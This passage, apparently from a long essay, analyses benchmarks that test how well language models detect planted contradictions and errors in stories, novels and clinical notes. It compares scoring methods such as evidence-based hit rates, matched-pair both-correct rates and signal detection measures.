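GPT-4 also found some types of contradiction more often than others. In the top-five task, it found 87.7% of numerical conflicts and 85.1% of plain negations, but only 50.0% of conflicts in emotion or mood. It found 89.0% of contradictions when the two sides were more than four sentences apart, but only 50.7% when both were in one sentence. Li and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suspect that the distant conflicts happened to be of easier types, but their figures do not separate the effect of type from that of distance.

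People also found the task hard. On a subset of 75 flawed and 75 clean documents, human readers flagged 36% of the flawed ones and found the planted sentence in 26.7%, while GPT-4 found it in 34.7%. Li and colleagues think readers lose track of details in long documents. The annotators who had earlier checked the contradictions had an easier job because they saw the two contradictory sentences highlighted.

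### How to make a plot hole

In ContraDoc, each error is in a single sentence. Ahuja and colleagues wanted errors that extend throughout a story, so their procedure rewrites most of the story.

1. GPT-4o divides a story into three acts.
2. It lists facts that the first act establishes and rates how much each one matters to the later acts. Only facts of middling importance stay in, because negating a trivial fact changes nothing and negating a central one produces nonsense.
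3. GPT-4-turbo rewrites the whole story with one of these facts negated and adjusts whatever else has to change.
4. A program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. The later acts now contradict the first.
5. A filter drops stories in which an act stayed the same or more than five things changed. GPT-4o then sees the altered lines marked and judges whether they create an error. The story survives if at least four of five such judgments are "yes".
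6. At least three people read the story and the proposed error, and a majority must accept the error as real.

One of the results is an Irish tale whose narrator eats a meal at the house of some girls. The girls go out, and he says he never saw them again. A few lines later, they are standing near him while two men carry in a corpse.

The human readers accepted about 70% of some 300 stories, leaving 207 flawed ones. The clean stories are an equal number of unaltered originals. Most stories in this set are fairy tales, myths and legends under 1,200 words. A second set, FlawedFictionsLong, has 97 flawed and 103 clean fairy tales that average 2,703 words. Paid annotators checked only a third of the longer stories, and the lead author checked the rest.

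### How often a correct "yes" pointed to the wrong place

The gap between plain accuracy and CEEval-Full, already worked out for Llama-3.3-70B, allows a comparison of all the models in FlawedFictions. Let *S* be sensitivity, *T* specificity and *H* the overall hit rate. When half the stories are flawed,

accuracy = (*S* + *T*) / 2

CEEval-Full = (*H* + *T*) / 2

Subtracting the second line from the first removes *T*:

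*S* − *H* = 2 × (accuracy − CEEval-Full)

The left side is the share of flawed stories that the model flagged but located wrongly. The table applies this equation to the published scores. Its last column divides the result by sensitivity, which gives the share of correct "yes" answers that had the wrong location.

| Reader | Accuracy | CEEval-Full | Flagged but wrongly located | Sensitivity | Wrong location among correct "yes" answers |
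|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 18% | 83% | 22% |
| Humans | 0.76 | 0.68 | 16% | 64% | 25% |
| o1, low reasoning effort | 0.71 | 0.65 | 12% | 44% | 27% |
| GPT-4-turbo, step-by-step prompt | 0.57 | 0.55 | 4% | 17% | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.57 | 0.38 | 38% | 73% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 80% | 99% | 81% |

The published scores are rounded to two decimals, so the doubled gap can be off by up to two percentage points. Ahuja and colleagues also report hit rates on the flawed stories alone, which we can use to check it. The difference is 0.83 − 0.64 = 0.19 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.99 − 0.18 = 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B.

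When GPT-4-turbo flagged a flawed story, it cited the wrong place roughly as often as o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the human readers, who were nine undergraduates studying English. The four differed greatly in how many plot holes they reported. GPT-4-turbo scores four times as well as the humans on the doubled gap because it flagged only 17% of the flawed stories, which gave it few chances to cite the wrong sentences.

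GPT-4-turbo's CEEval-Full score of 0.55 is only slightly better than the 0.50 a model would get by always answering "no". Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its extended thinking mode, also scored 0.55. It flagged and correctly located 67% of the plot holes, against GPT-4-turbo's 13%, but its false alarms on more than half of the clean stories cancelled out that advantage.

Ahuja and colleagues report a CEEval-Full of 0.00 for their random baseline, which does not fit the metric's definition. A coin flip would answer "no" on half of the clean stories, or a quarter of all stories, and get full credit for each. It should therefore score about 0.25 even if it never named a right sentence. A score of 0.00 would be correct for the flawed stories alone. The difference affects how weak models compare with chance. Llama-3.1-8B's 0.10 seems better than random in the published table, but it is less than half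 of the score expected from a coin flip.

Another baseline ran a small model, trained to recognise contradictions between two sentences, on every pair of sentences in a story. Two sentences can clash out of context without creating a plot hole, and nearly every story contained such a pair. The baseline therefore flagged all of the flawed stories and about 94% of the clean ones. It cited the right sentences in only 2% of the flawed stories, but its F1 was still 0.68, higher than GPT-4o's 0.56.

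### More alarms, few more findings

Changes that seem to improve a model may only make it more likely to answer "yes". When Ahuja and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet two worked examples before each story, it flagged 96% of the flawed stories, up from 83%. But its overall hit rate barely moved, from 0.64 to 0.66, and its specificity, the share of unflawed stories it correctly left unflagged, fell from about 0.69 to 0.20.

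Reasoning effort had a similar effect on o3-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model that works through a problem before it answers. Going from low to high effort raised its accuracy from 0.55 to 0.63 but lowered its CEEval-Full from 0.52 to 0.47. This happened because it flagged 57% of the flawed stories, up from 17%, but located the error in only 25%, up from 12%. So in about two thirds of the extra correct verdicts, it did not identify the right sentences. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), a later study that trains models on FlawedFictions, uses o3-mini's 63% accuracy as its point of comparison. It reports only accuracy, so it does not show the drop in CEEval-Full.

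In another setup, a second copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reviewed each plot hole that the first reported. If the second copy rejected the report, the first tried again, up to five times in all. Adding this check reduced false alarms on clean stories from about 31% to 15%, but it also reduced the overall hit rate from 0.64 to 0.51. Neither change is visible in the CEEval-Full score, which went from 0.67 to 0.68.

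Always answering "no" would score 0.51 on the longer stories, and no model did much better. The best score, 0.53, came from o1 and from GPT-4-turbo with a step-by-step prompt. GPT-4-turbo got this score while flagging 6% of the flawed stories and locating the error in 3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet located the error in 47% and its extended-thinking version in 46%, far more than any other model. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 0.29 because it also flagged about nine in ten clean stories. It would still be more useful than GPT-4-turbo to a writer who wants every possible plot hole pointed out.

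Ahuja and colleagues also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the added check to look for plot holes in stories written by language models. It flagged 14% of the original fairy tales and between 27% and 53% of modern retellings, depending on the model that wrote them. The increase is a good reason to suspect that the retellings have more plot holes. However, the rates are based on the detector's verdicts, not confirmed plot holes, and the 14% is close to its false-alarm rate on clean stories.

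### Deleting the evidence and asking again

Tan and colleagues delete the cited sentences and ask again, a procedure they call "redact-and-retry". They keep the verdict from the first round, so the second can improve only the evidence.

With this method, GPT-4o's overall hit rate on ContraDoc rose from 0.536 to 0.634, but it cited 6.4 sentences per correctly flagged document instead of 2.1. Tan and colleagues therefore added a filter that gave the model the pooled sentences and had it select the inconsistent ones, with a minimum of one. This shortened the list to 2.3 sentences and lowered the hit rate to 0.571. Among correctly flagged documents, evidence precision after filtering was 0.383, compared with 0.349 for a single direct question.

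The result for LLaMA 3.2 90B is less clear. With the filter, its hit rate when correct rose from 0.669 to 0.707, but its overall hit rate fell from 0.412 to 0.408. Since its sensitivity stayed at 0.616, the overall rate should have been 0.616 × 0.707 = 0.44, not 0.408. It is therefore uncertain from the published figures whether the filter helped this model find more contradictions.

No single method gave the most accurate verdicts across models. GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.680 with a direct question or redact-and-retry, 0.744 with a majority vote over several answers, and 0.765 when it reviewed its own first answer. Its best method for evidence was therefore tied for worst on verdicts. For LLaMA 3.2 90B the order reversed, with accuracy of 0.681 for a direct question or redact-and-retry, 0.637 for a majority vote, and 0.577 for self-review.

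GPT-4o needed 2.95 retries on average for flawed documents and 2.88 for clean documents that it had wrongly flagged. It ran out of objections only slightly sooner when there was nothing to find, so the number of retries was almost no guide to whether a contradiction existed.

Redact-and-retry made the most difference on documents with two planted sentences. When asked directly, GPT-4o flagged 88% of these documents but never cited both planted sentences. It cited about two sentences each time, which suggests that it reported one conflict and stopped. Deleting the cited sentences and asking again raised the share of documents with both planted sentences cited to 35%, but the filter then cut this to 5%. The filter's prompt contained only the pooled sentences, not the document. It may have removed so many planted sentences because they looked harmless when the sentence they contradicted was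 not in the pool.

### Rewarding the right sentence in training

A model can also learn to locate contradictions if its training rewards it for doing so. In *Think Wider, Detect Sharper*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The researchers used another model, DeepSeek-V3, to plant contradictions in stories and invented articles, so that the training texts differed from ContraDoc's. The small models first learned to imitate reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. They then went through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

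On a clean document, the main reward is 1 for "no" and 0 for "yes". On a flawed document, it is 0 for "no", −1 for "yes" with the wrong evidence, and up to 2 for "yes" with the right evidence. A model that correctly answers "yes" on a flawed document but cites the wrong evidence therefore scores lower than one that incorrectly answers "no".

The effect on guessing is easy to work out. Let *p* be the probability that a document is flawed and *q* the probability that the model would cite all the right evidence if it is, and suppose partial hits do not occur. Then

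expected reward for "yes" = *p* × (2*q* − (1 − *q*)) = *p*(3*q* − 1)

expected reward for "no" = 1 − *p*

At even odds, answering "yes" is worthwhile only if *q* is above two thirds. If the reward depended on the verdict alone, answering "yes" would be worthwhile whenever *p* was above one half, even if the model could not locate the problem.

Another reward increases with the share of the document's sentences that the model mentions in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues had noticed that models often looked at different sentences on different attempts and so gave different answers. The table compares the fully trained models with the same models before training, when they were only prompted to reason step by step. Sensitivity, specificity and hit rate are calculated from the published scores on ContraDoc. "Combined accuracy" counts a "yes" on a flawed document as correct only if the model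 also gives the right evidence.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Overall hit rate | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 70% | 34% | 43% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 68% | 57% | 45% | 51.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, before | 54% | 58% | 30% | 43.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, after | 59% | 63% | 39% | 51.1% |

Llama's combined accuracy rose by 12.6 points, mostly because it raised fewer false alarms. It found hardly any more contradictions, while Qwen found more. Both models ended only just above the 49.6% that always answering "no" would score.

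The improvement in locating contradictions is also hard to attribute to the localization reward. Chen and colleagues trained versions of the models with only some of the rewards. Adding the reward for verdict and evidence to the reward for correct formatting raised Llama's hit rate when correct from 0.596 to 0.625, but lowered Qwen's from 0.662 to 0.630. Adding the coverage reward brought both to about 0.66 and raised the share of sentences mentioned in Llama's reasoning from 25% to 85%. But a reference to a range such as "sentences 1 to 3" counts as mentioning all three, so a model can mention much of a document without examining each sentence.

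### Newer models on ContraDoc

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports a ContraDoc result that again covers only the yes/no verdict. It compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with "decision models", which choose between fixed labels and write no text. GPT-6 Sol missed 31% of the flawed documents and raised false alarms on 13% of the clean ones, for a balanced accuracy of 77.7%. The best decision model, from Perplexity, reached 75.0%.

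The formula from the first section, which subtracts guesses from verdicts, estimates that GPT-6 Sol found the contradiction in about 64% of the flawed documents. Among older models whose evidence is on record, the formula comes close for GPT-4 (35% against a measured overall hit rate of 35.6%). It is less accurate for GPT-4o under a direct question (61% against 54%) and for PaLM 2 (26% against 34%), so 64% is a rough estimate. It may also understate what the model can do, because Liu and colleagues asked only for a verdict and a probability, and GPT-4's verdicts on the same documents had improved a great deal when it had to quote evidence.

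*Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) tests whether newer models notice planted flaws in studies that estimate the effects of climate policies. When the flaw was an error in the text rather than an omission, Claude Opus 4.8 detected every case and even the small Llama 3.1 8B detected 95%, but the models differed greatly in how often they flagged clean versions. On the full set of 33 flawed variants, GPT-4o detected a flaw in 73–76% and located the flaw in 64–70%, a much smaller gap than most models showed on FlawedFictions.

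### Traces of the edit

Because the test makers know what they changed, scoring takes little work and a model's misses are easy to count. They can also vary the type or position of the error. The risk is that the change itself reveals the answer.

Liu and colleagues found that, in ContraDoc, Perplexity's decision model flagged 91% of the documents with an inserted sentence but only 32% of those with a replaced one. The model may be detecting that an inserted sentence interrupts the text, rather than that it contradicts something. But insertions may also be easier to detect because they leave the original statement in place, so the document contains a direct contradiction. A replacement removes that statement and leaves only a conflict with details elsewhere. Yes/no verdicts cannot distinguish between these explanations. Asking for both conflicting passages could, because a model that detected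 only an interruption could not identify what the inserted sentence contradicts. ContraDoc's answer key does not require both passages.

Limits on perplexity give only partial protection. Chen and colleagues allowed an edit to raise a document's perplexity by at most 1%. Perplexity is based on the average surprise per token, so in a document of 38 equally long sentences one replacement can use up the allowance for all of them. If the rest of the text is unaffected, the new sentence's perplexity *P*′ and the old one's *P* must satisfy

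(1/38) × ln(*P*′/*P*) ≤ ln(1.01), so *P*′/*P* ≤ 1.01³⁸ ≈ 1.46

A planted sentence could therefore be 46% more perplexing than the one it replaced and still pass.

Planted errors can be hard for people to spot. In *LegalWiz*, Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025) planted contradictions in invented legal documents, and human reviewers noticed them in only 43% of cases. But an edit that people miss may still leave cues that a model can use. *FLAWS*, a set of 713 paper–error pairs in which language models planted the errors, also raises the question of whether such tests become harder as better models write the errors.

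Planted errors also may not resemble the ones people make, as Li and colleagues acknowledge about ContraDoc. A writer who changes a character's age in one chapter but forgets to change it in the next leaves a different kind of error from a program that negates a sentence, and a model that detects one kind may not detect the other.

### Flaws in the clean stories

FlawedFictions has a more obvious possible cue. Its flawed stories contain two acts that a language model rewrote, while its clean stories are untouched originals, many of them old and widely available. A model being tested could answer "yes" because the prose sounds modern or because it remembers the original.

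To test this, Ahuja and colleagues replaced the clean stories with the complete rewrites from step 3, which also contain machine-written prose but in which all three acts agree on the changed fact. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same as before, which is evidence against style or memory being the main reason for their verdicts. In a second version, GPT-4o added material to each flawed story to explain the contradiction away. Both models did much worse on those stories. They may have overlooked the explanations, or the explanations may not have resolved the contradictions. Nobody checked these rewritten stories for remaining errors, because readers would have had to search each one from scratch.

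The unaltered originals may also contain errors. Ahuja and colleagues showed people some of the plot holes that models had reported in these stories. A majority of the readers accepted 8 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 37 reports, 4 of o3-mini's 17, and 2 of GPT-4o-mini's 54. The researchers removed the stories with accepted reports before computing the final scores, but errors that no model reported could remain, as could natural errors in the stories with planted contradictions. A model that finds a natural error in one of these flawed stories gets credit for its verdict but not for its evidence. Some of the 18% of flawed stories that Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged but was scored as locating wrongly may therefore contain a genuine second plot hole.

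## Matched pairs of flawed and clean documents

When a document has no error, a model that correctly answers "no" has no evidence to cite, so scoring evidence cannot test that answer. Test makers can instead take two versions of a document that differ only in the error, ask the model about each separately, and give credit only if it flags the flawed version and clears the clean one. The lighthouse story makes such a *matched pair* if Marsh never learned to swim in one version and learned as a girl in the other. A model that answers "yes" to every text gets half the verdicts right but earns no credit for any pair.

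### Chance, ceiling and floor

Zhang and Beheshti call the share of pairs with two right verdicts the *both-correct rate*. A pair has four possible outcomes:

| | "No" to the clean version | "Yes" to the clean version |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to the flawed version | both correct | both flagged |
| "No" to the flawed version | both cleared | both wrong |

If the verdicts on the two versions are independent of each other, then

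both-correct rate = sensitivity × specificity

A coin flip for each document gets both documents in a pair right 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. More generally, a guesser that answers "yes" with probability *g* gets both right with probability *g*(1 − *g*). This is highest at *g* = 0.5, and a guesser that answers "yes" nine times in ten gets both right 9% of the time.

The rate also has a ceiling, which holds with or without independence. Every both-correct pair contains a flawed text that the model flagged and a clean text that it cleared, so

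both-correct rate ≤ the smaller of sensitivity and specificity

A model that always answers "error" has a specificity of 0, so its both-correct rate is 0, even though its F1 is 2/3 when half the texts are flawed.

There is a floor as well. The top row of the table adds up to the sensitivity, and the right-hand column adds up to the false-alarm rate, which is 1 − specificity. Subtracting the column from the row removes the "both flagged" pairs:

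both correct − both wrong = sensitivity + specificity − 1

The share of "both wrong" pairs cannot be negative, so the both-correct rate is at least sensitivity + specificity − 1. If a model's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, its both-correct rate must lie between 80% and 90%, so scoring by pairs adds little information. If both are 60%, the rate can be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

### Separating ability from bias

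Psychologists faced the same problem when they tested how well people notice faint lights and sounds, because someone who reports a tone on every trial never misses one. They addressed it with signal detection theory, which separates how well an observer can tell two things apart from how readily the observer says "yes". The classic account is David Green and John Swets's 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*.

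Applied to error detection, the simplest version assumes that each text arouses some amount of suspicion in the model. The amounts follow a bell curve with mean *d′*/2 for flawed texts and −*d′*/2 for clean ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model answers "yes" when its suspicion exceeds a threshold *c*, called the criterion. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same equations to model human memory tests:

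sensitivity = Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−*d′*/2 − *c*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. A model with a larger *d′* tells flawed and clean texts apart better, and one with a lower *c* answers "yes" more readily. The table keeps *d′* at 1 and changes only *c*. It assumes that half the texts are flawed and that the two verdicts in a pair are independent.

| Criterion *c* | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 | Both-correct rate |
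|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 93% | 0.45 | 29% |
| 0 | 69% | 69% | 0.69 | 48% |
| −1 | 93% | 31% | 0.71 | 29% |
| −2 | 99% | 7% | 0.68 | 7% |

Ability is the same in every row. Over the last three rows, F1 barely changes, while the both-correct rate falls from 48% to 7%. The both-correct rate therefore penalizes bias heavily, so it is not a pure measure of ability either. Solving the equations for *d′* gives an estimate of ability alone, *d′* = *z*(sensitivity) + *z*(specificity), where *z* is the inverse of Φ.

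A change of criterion moves hits and false alarms in the same direction. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026), a study of when language models apply a user's preferences, explains that a loss of ability tends to raise false alarms and lower hits.

The theory fits language models reasonably well. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were AI-written after a prompt stated that either 20% or 80% of them were. In 24 of 72 comparisons, a model gave nearly every text the same answer whichever share the prompt stated, so the experiment could not detect a shift in its criterion. In the 14 comparisons where no condition was this extreme, the criterion shifted reliably every time, while *d′* shifted reliably in only three.

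### Contrast sets

Matched pairs also control for some surface cues. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked the makers of language tests to edit their own items by hand, in small ways that usually change the right answer. One item has a photograph of two chow dogs face to face and a sentence that describes it correctly. Changing "two" to "three", or the dogs to cats, makes the sentence false. An item and its edited versions form a *contrast set*, and a model is "consistent" on the set only if it gets every member right. The both-correct rate measures this consistency on sets of two.

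The edits are small so that any cue in the rest of the item appears in both versions and cannot help a model tell them apart. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, and models did worse on them than on the original tests, by up to 25%. About a week of one person's work produced roughly 1,000 items.

Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". Failing one shows that a model has not learned the intended distinction, but passing does not show that it has. One reason is that the edit itself can contain a cue. In the lighthouse pair, only the flawed version contains "never", so a model that flags any text with that word judges both versions correctly.

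### True and false claims about novels

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) applies the same scoring to whole books in a test called NoCha, but keeps the document the same and changes the claim about it. Readers of 67 novels, nearly all published in 2023 or 2024, wrote 1,001 pairs of claims, with one true and one false claim in each pair. The model receives the entire book and one claim at a time, and must label both claims correctly. One pair, shown on the NoCha website, concerns a "key" in *The Tainted Cup* that is really a cure for poisoning. The true claim is that a character cannot work out what kind of portal the key opens, and the false claim is that she can.

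The best model, GPT-4o, got 55.8% of the pairs right, and every open model scored below 25%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized 83.5% of the false claims but only 55.3% of the true ones, so it got 41.0% of the pairs right. Human readers agreed with the answer key on 148 of 152 claims (97.4%). That rate counts single claims, so it is not directly comparable with the pair scores, but even if all four disagreements fell in different pairs, the readers would have got about 95% of the pairs right.

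Much stronger models have since replaced all of these. Small models have improved too. In *CLIPPER* (2025), fine-tuning on synthetic claims about books raised the NoCha scores of the three models with under ten billion parameters from below 25% to above 25%.

Karpinska and colleagues also asked the models to explain each answer before giving it, and three of them checked the explanations for seven books they had read. Among correctly labelled claims, the explanation was wrong for 21.7% of GPT-4o's, 16.9% of Claude 3 Opus's and 65.9% of Gemini Flash 1.5's. One false claim was that a mystery novel gives no hint of how its first victim dies until chapter 11. GPT-4o correctly rejected it, but cited a bloody handprint and a dripping weapon from the prologue, which had nothing to do with the murder. The victim was poisoned, and the real hint was a remark about having a drink with him.

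### Fifteen models and four sets of clinical notes

Zhang and Beheshti's study, from August 2026, is the fullest application of matched pairs to error detection. It used four existing sets of clinical notes: MS-Test (286 pairs) and MedErrBench-EN (104) in English, MedErrBench-CN (100) in Chinese, and MedRECT-JA (190) in Japanese. The two notes in a pair differ in one sentence. For example, the flawed note might name *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as the cause of an infection where the correct note names *Haemophilus influenzae*. The models never saw the two notes together.

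The 15 open models had 3 to 70 billion parameters, and five were specialized in medicine. Each model read every set in four configurations, for a total of 240 runs. One prompt was neutral, and the other told the model to prefer "no error" if in doubt. Each prompt was used once with the model always choosing the most probable next word and once with random sampling.

Thirteen of the 15 models had an average both-correct rate below 25%. The table shows eight of them and adds the share of "both wrong" pairs, calculated from the identity above. That share is approximate because the published sensitivities and specificities also cover some unpaired notes.

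| Model | Both-correct rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Both wrong (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | 28.0% | 69.4% | 51.4% | 7% |
| UltraMedical 70B | 25.7% | 47.0% | 73.5% | 5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 23.1% | 61.2% | 56.0% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 20.0% | 63.6% | 51.4% | 5% |
| UltraMedical 8B | 20.0% | 43.4% | 65.0% | 12% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 10.2% | 85.2% | 21.0% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.1% | 88.8% | 10.9% | 7% |
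| Gemma 3-4B | 4.6% | 94.2% | 7.2% | 3% |
| Coin flips | 25% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Mistral 7B, Gemma 3-4B and Llama 3.2-3B got the best F1 scores on MS-Test but the worst both-correct rates, between 4.5% and 5.9%. The only proprietary model Zhang and Beheshti ran on this set, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, got 42.3% of the pairs right, but its F1 of 0.66 was slightly lower than the three models' averages of 0.67 to 0.68. Choosing by F1 would therefore favor a model that rarely separates a flawed note from its twin over one that does so in about four pairs out of ten.

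F1 was less misleading on MedErrBench-EN, where two of the three best models by F1 were also among the three best by both-correct rate. Across all four sets, however, the correlation between the two measures was close to zero.

Zhang and Beheshti describe the 13 models as below the level of random pairwise discrimination, which makes the models look worse than they are. Coin flips would get both notes right in 25% of pairs and both wrong in another 25%. Llama 3.1-70B got both right in about 20% of pairs and both wrong in about 5%. When it gave the two notes different verdicts, it was right about four times in five, clearly better than guessing. Its both-correct rate is low because it usually gave both notes the same verdict.

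In all 60 combinations of model and dataset, the both-correct rate was lower than sensitivity × specificity, averaging 0.73 times that product. This is to be expected when two notes differ by only one sentence. A model whose verdict depended only on the shared text would give both notes the same verdict and get no pairs right, while coin flips would get a quarter of them right.

Bias also explains some of the ranking. Gemma 3-27B and UltraMedical 8B have nearly the same *d′* when it is calculated from their average rates, about 0.24 and 0.22, but UltraMedical 8B got twice as many pairs right because it flagged far fewer notes. A different prompt can change this bias. On MedErrBench-EN, the both-correct rate of Llama 3.1-70B ranged from 9.0% with the neutral prompt to 45.2% with the cautious one. However, no single prompt is likely to suit every setting, because the bias also depends on the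 dataset. Qwen 3-8B, for example, flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones.

### The right sentence and a false alarm on its twin

The prompts also asked each model to quote the error before giving its verdict. Zhang and Beheshti examined these quotations in the pairs where a model had flagged both notes, the most common kind of failure. On MS-Test, the quotation from the flawed note overlapped the error sentence 69% of the time, compared with 12.6% for a sentence picked at random. An exact fragment or 60% of the words counted as overlap, but a stricter check using numerical representations of meaning gave a similar 65–67%.

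The models here cited the right place but still flagged the clean twin, the reverse of FlawedFictions, where models gave the right verdict but cited the wrong place. Zhang and Beheshti conclude that models can locate the relevant content but cannot judge it. However, they caution that the models may be quoting the sentence because it is the most prominent in the note, such as the one with the diagnosis.

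The prompts make this quite plausible because they list the kinds of error to look for, including errors in diagnosis, treatment and causal organism, and the planted errors are of these kinds. A model that tends to answer "yes" and must quote something may well quote the diagnosis, whether or not it is wrong.

The clean twins can test this because each has a correct sentence in place of the error, so a model that quotes that sentence cannot be reacting to a mistake. The last column of the table averages the published rates for the 15 models.

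| Dataset | Random sentence | Quoted the error sentence in the flawed note | Quoted the corresponding sentence in the clean note |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Test | 12.6% | 69% | 43% |
| MedErrBench-EN | 9.3% | 87% | 82% |
| MedErrBench-CN | 27.7% | 70% | 64% |
| MedRECT-JA | 10.1% | 42% | 26% |

On MedErrBench-EN, the models quoted the key sentence almost as often when it was correct as when it was wrong, so the 87% is weak evidence that they noticed the error. On MS-Test, the error raised the rate by 26 points, so the sentence's prominence cannot fully explain why models quoted it there. The gap between flawed and clean notes varies even more across individual models. On MedErrBench-EN, Qwen 3-8B quoted the key sentence in about 95% of both the flawed and the clean notes. On MedRECT-JA, Qwen 3-32B quoted it in 92% of the flawed notes and 45% of the clean ones.

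The second half of the conclusion, that models cannot judge what they locate, fits only some of the failures. In an average of 38% of the MS-Test pairs where the model flagged both notes, it quoted the key sentence in both, so it objected to that sentence both with and without the error. In about another 32%, it quoted the error in the flawed note but something else in the clean note. A model that found the real error and then raised an unrelated false alarm would produce this pattern. The analysis also leaves out every pair that a model got right, so it underestimates how often models that quote the error also judge correctly.

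Missing medical knowledge could also explain some of these failures. A model may identify the choice of organism as something to check but lack the information to determine which organism fits the symptoms. This weakness differs from overlooking the contradiction when a woman who cannot swim goes swimming, which a reader can detect from the text alone.

Apart from the runs with GPT-5 mini, the results cover only open models of up to 70 billion parameters, without worked examples or fine-tuning. All the errors are substitutions, because the public datasets with matched notes contain no other kind. A model might do better or worse when a false statement has been added or an important finding left out.

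### Choosing between the two versions

Newer models do much better on pairs, at least in a related task. *SciTrue* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 352 pairs. Each pair presented a claim from a scientific paper, once with the original table or figure and once with a slightly altered copy that no longer supported the claim. When the models judged each item separately, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 74.4% of the pairs right and GPT-5.5 got 69.9%. When they saw both versions at once and had to choose the one that supported the claim, they were right 97.7% and 97.4% of the time.

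Much of this jump would occur without any gain in ability. Choosing between two versions requires only a comparison, with no criterion for when to call a document flawed, and signal detection theory predicts an accuracy of Φ(*d′*/√2). If Claude Fable 5's separate verdicts were unbiased and independent, it would have to get about 86% of them right to get both right in 74.4% of pairs, since 0.86² ≈ 0.74. That corresponds to a *d′* of about 2.2 and a predicted accuracy of 94% when choosing between the two versions.

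The remaining few points may come from features the two versions share. A vaguely worded claim can make both look doubtful, and comparing them directly cancels this out. Results for a group of three models support this explanation. The group gave both members of a pair the same label in 27.3% of cases, and even the best single threshold for all items raised its score by only half a point. Its bias varied from item to item, so no single adjustment can correct it.

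A side-by-side choice is therefore a good measure of whether a model can detect the difference, but it overstates how well the model would do with one document on its own. The order of the two versions can also bias the choice. In one check by Bao and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 chose correctly 97% of the time when the supporting version came first and 82% when it came second.

Even when questions are asked separately, a system can compare items if it can work out which ones belong together. Bao and colleagues matched items by their identical claims and assumed that each pair contained one supported and one unsupported item. This raised the three-model group's score from 72.2% to 93.5%. The rules allowed this matching, but a test of whether a system can check a single document has to prevent it.

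### Reviews of papers with broken reasoning

Pairs are also useful when the output is a long text with no yes/no verdict. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) altered the research logic of nearly 150 full papers and studied the reviews that language models wrote for them. As the title indicates, the models missed the faults.

Reading only the reviews of the broken papers could have made the reviewer seem better at finding flaws. A reviewer that criticizes every paper will also criticize a broken one, and some of its complaints may sound relevant. Comparing the reviews of the broken and clean versions shows whether the broken reasoning affected the review. The study dates from 2025, so its results do not show how the strongest current models would do.

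### What pairs miss and what evidence misses

The three invented models from the first section show how the two remedies differ. Each finds the contradiction in 30 of 100 flawed texts and guesses on the rest, with a different rate of "yes" guesses for each model. Suppose that each flawed text has a clean twin. The models find nothing in the clean twins, so they guess on all of them, independently and at the same rates as before.

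| "Yes" rate when nothing is found | Both-correct rate | Overall hit rate | Findings among both-correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33.3% | 30% | 81% |
| 50% | 32.5% | 30% | 46% |
| 90% | 9.3% | 30% | 32% |

The both-correct rate distinguishes the third model, which flags nearly everything, from the other two, whereas the hit rate is the same for all three. But it barely separates the first two models, even though more than half of the second model's correct pairs depend on a lucky guess. Requiring a model to clear the clean twin as well does not filter out lucky guesses, because the model is equally likely to clear it after a lucky guess as after finding the flaw. The last column is therefore identical to the hit rate when correct from the section on scoring.

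Pairs have an advantage when the evidence isn't confined to particular sentences. Annotators judged that 47.9% of a sample of NoCha pairs required reasoning over the whole book, so a short list of sentences couldn't serve as the answer key for those pairs. The drawback is that someone has to produce a clean version of every flawed document.

A stricter test could combine the two remedies and give credit only if the model cites the right evidence in the flawed version and finds no problem in the clean one. The invented models would score 27%, 15% and 3%. A model that quotes the diagnosis in every clinical note and always objects to it would fail. However, a model that only reacts to the word "never" in the lighthouse story would still pass, unless the answer key requires sentence 7 as well as sentence 4.

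## Errors in real documents

Matched pairs require an error-free version of every document, which nobody can guarantee for a long professional document. Suppose each statement in a report has an independent 1% chance of conflicting with something else in the report. A report with 300 statements then has only a 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5% chance of containing no conflict. A program that always answers "yes, there is an error" would be correct on about 95% of such reports, and there would be too few error-free reports for its false alarms to show that it cannot detect errors.

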